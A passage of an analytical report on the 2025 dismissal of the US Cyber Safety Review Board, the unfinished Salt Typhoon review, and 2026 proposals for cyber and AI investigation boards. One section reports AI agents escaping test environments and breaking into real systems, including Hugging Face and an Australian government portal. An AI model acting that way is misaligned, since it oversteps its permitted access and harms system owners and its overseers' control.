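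Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, accepted part of this. In a letter to the new secretary, Kristi Noem, on 29 January, which the committee published, he recognised every president's right to his own advisers. He objected to dismissing the old ones before qualified replacements were ready, and he noted that the board's charter called for appointments without regard to political affiliation. That requirement is hard to reconcile with Harrell's "synergies". Green's argument establishes that the administration could replace the members, but not that it had to stop a review Green himself had treated as urgent six weeks before.

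**The board's value for money.** The newsletter Cybersect's *CISA CSRB* gave the fullest defence of Huffman's stated reason. Its author, who said he liked and respected several of the members, thought the board's three reports gathered political consensus but lacked the technical detail an engineer would need to work out what had gone wrong. He wanted an investigator more like the NTSB, with full-time experts and less interest in blame. Much of this resembles Wheeler's criticism, and it supports improving the board more than dismissing its members. His claim that none of the reports added to public understanding went too far, because the Microsoft review had revealed that the company's published explanation of the stolen key was wrong.

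### Reviewing an incident that was still going on

JD Work, a professor at the National Defense University, raised a different objection on X, saying the board had undercut itself by investigating an active incident when its purpose was to study incidents afterwards. The facts support him on this. Three days before the board's first meeting, CISA and FBI officials acknowledged that the hackers were still inside US telecommunications networks, and the board was drawing on the same agencies that were trying to remove them.

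Greene later agreed with much of this. He wrote that the board should not start a review during an incident, because the review would distract responders and could discourage companies from sharing information. His conversations with the carriers had given him good reason to fear that they would share less. He still thought Salt Typhoon clearly deserved a review at the right time, and he wanted the administration to appoint new members to the board.

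The executive order made an early start likely because it called for a review when the government formed a group to coordinate its response to an ongoing incident. But the order set no starting date for these later reviews, so DHS could have announced this one and then waited. Schmitt and his colleagues were pressing DHS to begin, and Easterly wanted a first meeting before the holidays.

A strict rule against reviewing live incidents could postpone some reviews indefinitely, because spies may stay in a network for years or leave it without anyone being sure they have gone. DHS had also put off a review of SolarWinds, which then never happened. A sensible compromise would have been to preserve documents and plan the review in December, but leave the carriers' engineers alone until they had finished their work.

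The objection does little to justify the dismissal. Neither Huffman nor the unnamed official mentioned it, and DHS could have paused the review without removing anyone. The objection was also weakening by then, because AT&T and Verizon announced in January that they had expelled the hackers.

### What is known about the motive

DHS gave two reasons for the dismissal, waste and unwelcome agendas, but neither fits this board well. The members were unpaid (SecureWorld, 2025), so dismissing them saved little beyond some staff time and expenses. The remark about agendas applied to every DHS committee, and nobody at the department has publicly tied it to anything the board did.

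Huffman dismissed the board in the same sentence of the memo as advisers on school safety and on piloting ships in the Great Lakes, which suggests that the memo was not aimed at this board in particular.

Wyden nevertheless linked the dismissal to Microsoft, writing on 21 January that killing the board "looks for all the world like payback" for the company's million-dollar gift to Trump's inaugural committee. The gift and the dismissal came close together, but he offered no document or witness to link them. Thompson's charge that Trump was trying to "stack the CSRB with loyalists" was also an inference, and stacking the board would have required new members. A grudge against Chris Krebs is a conceivable motive, but he had resigned before Huffman sent the memo. Noem had told senators that month that CISA, which ran the board, had gone "far off mission". Her remark is evidence of hostility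 to the agency, but not of a decision about the board.

Castro attributed the dismissal to the new team's wish to clear out anyone left over from Biden's. This is also an inference, but it fits the memo's date and breadth and the official's remark about the president's agenda. It could be true even if no one at DHS had considered Salt Typhoon.

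## Attempts to restore or replace the board, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025 Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Noem asking her to rethink the board before appointing anyone to it. He requested a report on how officials chose incidents and members, how the board decided on its recommendations, and whether full-time members or subpoena power would improve its work. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Garbarino Urges Trump Administration to Examine Cyber Safety Review Board’s Efficacy* (2025) quotes his letter at length.

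Garbarino worried most about conflicts of interest. He thought it impossible to guarantee that part-time members would set aside their employers' interests. He also suspected that technology executives, who deal with CISA constantly, might "curry favor with the CISA Director" to win a seat and then investigate a competitor, though he gave no example of this happening. He expected companies to share less with a board that included their rivals, and he opposed subpoena power while these concerns persisted.

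His complaint about secrecy was fair, since DHS had never explained why three federal officials withdrew from the Microsoft review. But the executive order required a review only when the government formed a coordination group, which it does for major incidents and not for everyday ones. He did not account for this when he argued that the order's broad wording should have produced "numerous reviews", given how many cyberattacks the country suffers every day. He also accused the board of ignoring Biden over SolarWinds, although the White House had agreed to that change.

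At the end of May, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Ron Wyden, Richard Blumenthal and Elissa Slotkin wrote to Noem asking DHS to reinstate the board immediately (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). They said the end of the Salt Typhoon review was depriving the public of a full account, and they asked for "clear root-cause analyses of each successful penetration". They also pointed out that Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's director of national intelligence, had cited the board's Microsoft review at a Senate hearing in March.

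The senators did not address conflicts of interest. They also overstated the board's record by listing SolarWinds among the incidents it had examined, even though Wyden, one of the signers, had complained for years that the board had never examined that incident.

DHS could have satisfied both letters by appointing new members under the existing order and changing the board's charter before its next review. It does not appear to have answered either letter publicly. By October 2026 Markwayne Mullin had replaced Noem as secretary. The department had still not announced any new members that November, when Newsweek published Hanson's (2026) review of the board's history, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*.

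### Greene's redesign

In September 2025 Greene proposed changes that went some way towards meeting Garbarino's concerns. He wanted the charter to state when a review was justified, and he offered five tests:

- The subject should be a specific incident, not a general issue or a hacking group.
- The incident should have caused serious, systemic harm, or been capable of it.
- The review should not duplicate work that others were already doing well.
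- The board should expect its report to produce tangible improvements in security.
- The incident should be over.

Greene applied the first test to the board's record. The Microsoft intrusion passed easily, and Log4j was "a close call". Lapsus$, a hacking group, failed because the board had brought no special government insight to the case. Salt Typhoon passed, except for the timing.

These tests would have made the board's choices easier to challenge, but some of them also give officials new ways to avoid an awkward case. DHS had defended skipping SolarWinds by arguing that others had studied it, which is the subject of Greene's third test. To apply the fourth, officials must predict the value of an investigation before it begins. Greene stated that the board did not exist to uncover "truth for truth's sake", but one of its most useful discoveries in the Microsoft case was that the company's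 public explanation was wrong.

He accepted that a board following these tests might go long periods without a case. Its support staff could spend that time as NTSB staff do between accidents, tracking whether anyone had carried out past recommendations and looking for trends.

Greene proposed appointing temporary voting members when regular members recused themselves. The board could already bring in experts for a single review, but it could not easily give them a vote. His change would have let it replace the three private-sector members who withdrew from the Microsoft review. Herr had suggested a similar change in 2024.

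Greene also wanted the board to have a limited power to compel cooperation, perhaps with appointed officials outside the board approving each use. He expected that companies would rarely resist once they knew the power existed. Outside approval would address the concern that industry members might use subpoenas against their competitors, but it would also let political appointees block a subpoena. Greene addressed his proposal to the administration, which would probably need Congress to create the power.

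Finally, he wanted to move the board's staff out of CISA, possibly to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House. This would help with the fears he had heard from Salt Typhoon's victims, but it would do little to protect the board from a president, because the national cyber director is a political appointee. In November 2026 the White House replaced the director, Sean Cairncross (Scripps News, *White House replaces Sean Cairncross as national cyber director amid widespread outages*, 2026).

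### Salt Typhoon without a review

No other body appears to have published the kind of account the board was preparing. In August 2025, American and allied security agencies issued a joint advisory that described the hackers' methods and gave technical advice on finding and removing them. The advisory was useful to network defenders, but it did not explain, company by company, why the American carriers had failed to keep the hackers out. Paul Rosenzweig, a DHS policy official under George W. Bush, wrote in November 2026 that the country "never got an independent review of the Chinese attack".

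Congress began working on remedies anyway. In September, Warner and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill to create a group from government and industry that would write voluntary security practices for telecommunications companies (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). Warner had wanted the board to establish which failures had let Salt Typhoon in. Without its findings, outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the new practices dealt with those failures, though the carriers may well know privately what went wrong and bring that knowledge to the group.

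### AI agents and a week of outages

Two developments in late 2026 gave people new reasons to want an investigator. The first was a series of break-ins by AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. During tests, some agents escaped the isolated environments meant to contain them and got into real systems. In one case, models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software.

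Johnson (2026) explained in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that the companies that ran these models largely controlled the investigations. They gave some access to outside evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research, but set the scope, terms and timing themselves. In one case, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal used by the Australian government's social services agency in June, but OpenAI did not learn of it until August. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the company did not notify his government until 10 September, when it wrote to a general email inbox.

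Voluntary cooperation is harder to rely on in this case than in the Microsoft review. Microsoft's customers knew about that intrusion before the board began work because the State Department had detected it. An AI company that discovers its own agent has broken into something may be the only party that knows, and it has financial and legal reasons to say little.

The second development was a run of outages within six days in November:

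- Microsoft's email service faltered worldwide for most of a day.
- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures at every airport in the country.
- A software bug at JPMorgan Chase led to online banking delays at several major banks.
- The classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) went offline.

Officials tied none of these failures to hackers. Most of the explanations Hanson collected came from the organisations that had failed. Microsoft blamed a defect in a fix it had installed in July, which caused trouble when traffic surged while nearly 14 percent of capacity was already offline for another reason. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the servers stopped responding. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect, partly because they focused on weaker hardware.

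The FAA's trouble affected 17 of its 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. Its early findings pointed to two sites that had flooded the network with data. At one of them, in Arkansas, the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router and was now helping the FAA investigate. The NSA cited routine maintenance.

Warner suspected that the outages had a common cause, with organisations rushing to patch flaws exposed by AI faster than their systems could absorb the changes. Microsoft's defect dated from July and the FAA's problem arose during router work, so the published explanations do not obviously point to a single cause. No federal agency had published an account examining the outages together.

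Rosenzweig argued in *Quo iisti CSRB?* (2026) that a board could have tested a theory like Warner's and checked the companies' "self-serving explanations". Silvers, by then a lawyer in private practice, told Newsweek that the need for independent reviews was "stronger than ever" because AI was making attacks faster and more severe. Lauren Zabierek, who used to work at CISA, pointed out that software can do serious harm without being attacked, which fits the outages better.

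The old board might not have helped with the November 2026 failures. None of its three completed reviews concerned an accidental failure, and Hanson concluded that nobody can know whether it would have taken up these. It had the authority to do so, because its charter relied on a 2016 presidential directive that defines a significant incident by the harm done, whether or not hackers caused it. But it never reviewed the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which was a similar opportunity. That is the best available evidence of what it would have done in November 2026, and it suggests that the board would not have opened a review.

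### The Markey bill and the ROOT CAUSE Act

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could belong to one party. Johnson described the proposed board as much like the National Transportation Safety Board, which also has five members serving five-year terms. The new board would have engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts on staff and could subpoena witnesses, but it would not assign legal fault.

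It would investigate hacks by AI agents that affected federal systems or critical infrastructure, including "near misses". It would also examine gaps in federal oversight, which would partly address Wyden's worry about self-protection.

On 17 November, during the outages, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to find the root causes of incidents and recommend ways to prevent others. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, noted that lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use.

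The table compares the two bills with the old board and the draft DHS sent to Congress in 2023. "Not reported" means that neither Johnson's nor Hanson's articles cover the point.

| | Old board | DHS draft, 2023 | Markey bill, 2026 | ROOT CAUSE Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | DHS, with CISA running it | DHS | Independent, coordinating with the commerce secretary | CISA |
| Who appoints members | CISA's director, by Representative Green's account | DHS secretary | President, with Senate consent | Not reported |
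| Protection from removal | None | None | Five-year terms, but no removal clause reported | Not reported |
| Full-time members | No | Not required | Not reported | Not reported |
| Subpoena power | No | Yes, if two-thirds of the federal members voting agreed | Yes | Not reported |
| Who starts a review | President, DHS secretary or CISA director | President, DHS secretary or two-thirds of the members | Not reported | The law would mandate reviews, according to Silvers |

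The choice of CISA as a home is surprising after Salt Typhoon, because companies could again fear a back channel during an emergency. CISA already had relevant staff and contacts, but it had gone without a Senate-confirmed director since January 2025, and Rosenzweig described the opposition to Trump's latest nominee as "fatal".

Markey's board would be more separate from the agencies it might have to criticise, but its remit seems narrower. An intrusion led by human spies rather than AI agents, such as Salt Typhoon, would apparently fall outside its main task, as would a faulty router. The ROOT CAUSE Act's stated purpose is broad enough to cover all of these.

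### Whether a law could have stopped the dismissal

No statute protected the old board's members from Huffman's memo, and the 2023 draft would not have protected them either. But the draft would have made the long vacancy harder to defend, because the text CISA published says the secretary "shall establish" the board and "shall assign permanent staff" to it. Had it passed, a department that left every seat empty for almost two years would have been disregarding an act of Congress, although someone might have had to sue to make it comply.

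Much the same is true of where the ROOT CAUSE Act would house its reviews. If the bill mandates reviews, as Silvers said, DHS could not lawfully drop one just by dismissing the people conducting it. Whether the secretary could still dismiss them would depend on the bill's rules for appointment and removal.

Of the four designs, only Markey's would clearly have protected the members from Huffman's memo, because an acting secretary of homeland security cannot dismiss presidential appointees to a body outside the department. The president could still try to dismiss them. A five-year term would not necessarily prevent this, because American courts have generally treated a fixed term as a limit on how long a member may serve, not a guarantee that the member may serve that long.

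Congress can go further and allow removal only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, the Supreme Court upheld that kind of limit for members of the Federal Trade Commission. Trump challenged it in March 2025 by dismissing Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without alleging any such cause. In September the Court let her dismissal take effect while it considered the case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. Most justices seemed inclined to side with the president when the Court heard argument that December, so at the end of 2025 a removal clause offered only weak protection.

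A board that only investigates might have had a better claim than a regulator to protection from removal. The Court has objected most strongly to limits on removing officials who exercise substantial executive power, and writing reports that assign no legal fault involves little such power. Subpoena power, the authority critics most wanted for the board, would weaken that argument somewhat and could have made its members easier to remove.

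In May 2025, Trump also removed Alvin Brown, vice chairman of the NTSB, the critics' preferred model. NTSB members have had statutory protection from removal without cause, and Brown sued. Trump removed him while the agency was investigating the collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington, so the contrast Montgomery had drawn with the NTSB in January held for less than four months.

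The crash investigation continued because the NTSB still had other members and its permanent staff. On the cyber board, the dismissed members had conducted the interviews themselves. A permanent staff would not have stopped Huffman from dismissing them, but it might have preserved enough of the Salt Typhoon review for new members to finish it.

### The position in December 2026

The Markey bill and the ROOT CAUSE Act were in committee in late November. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

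Starks (2026) reported in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Garbarino, who had become chair of the full House Homeland Security Committee, will therefore lose control of its agenda. Silvers said many people in cybersecurity hoped the new Congress would take up the Luttrell-Torres proposal. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

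The debate was also shifting from investigating incidents to regulating AI companies. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that at a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised investigations of the agents' break-ins and new rules for the companies. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, first wanted to know where existing laws fell short. He warned that a regulation might take two or three years to write, by which time the technology would have changed.

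Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the same hearing that the break-ins "trace back to human decisions" about how to build the test environments and supervise the agents. He argued for holding the companies responsible under existing law. That requires finding out what those decisions were, and for now the companies do most of the investigating themselves.

The Cyber Safety Review Board still had no members. DHS could appoint new ones without waiting for any of these bills to pass, but the new members would have no more legal protection than those it dismissed in January 2025.
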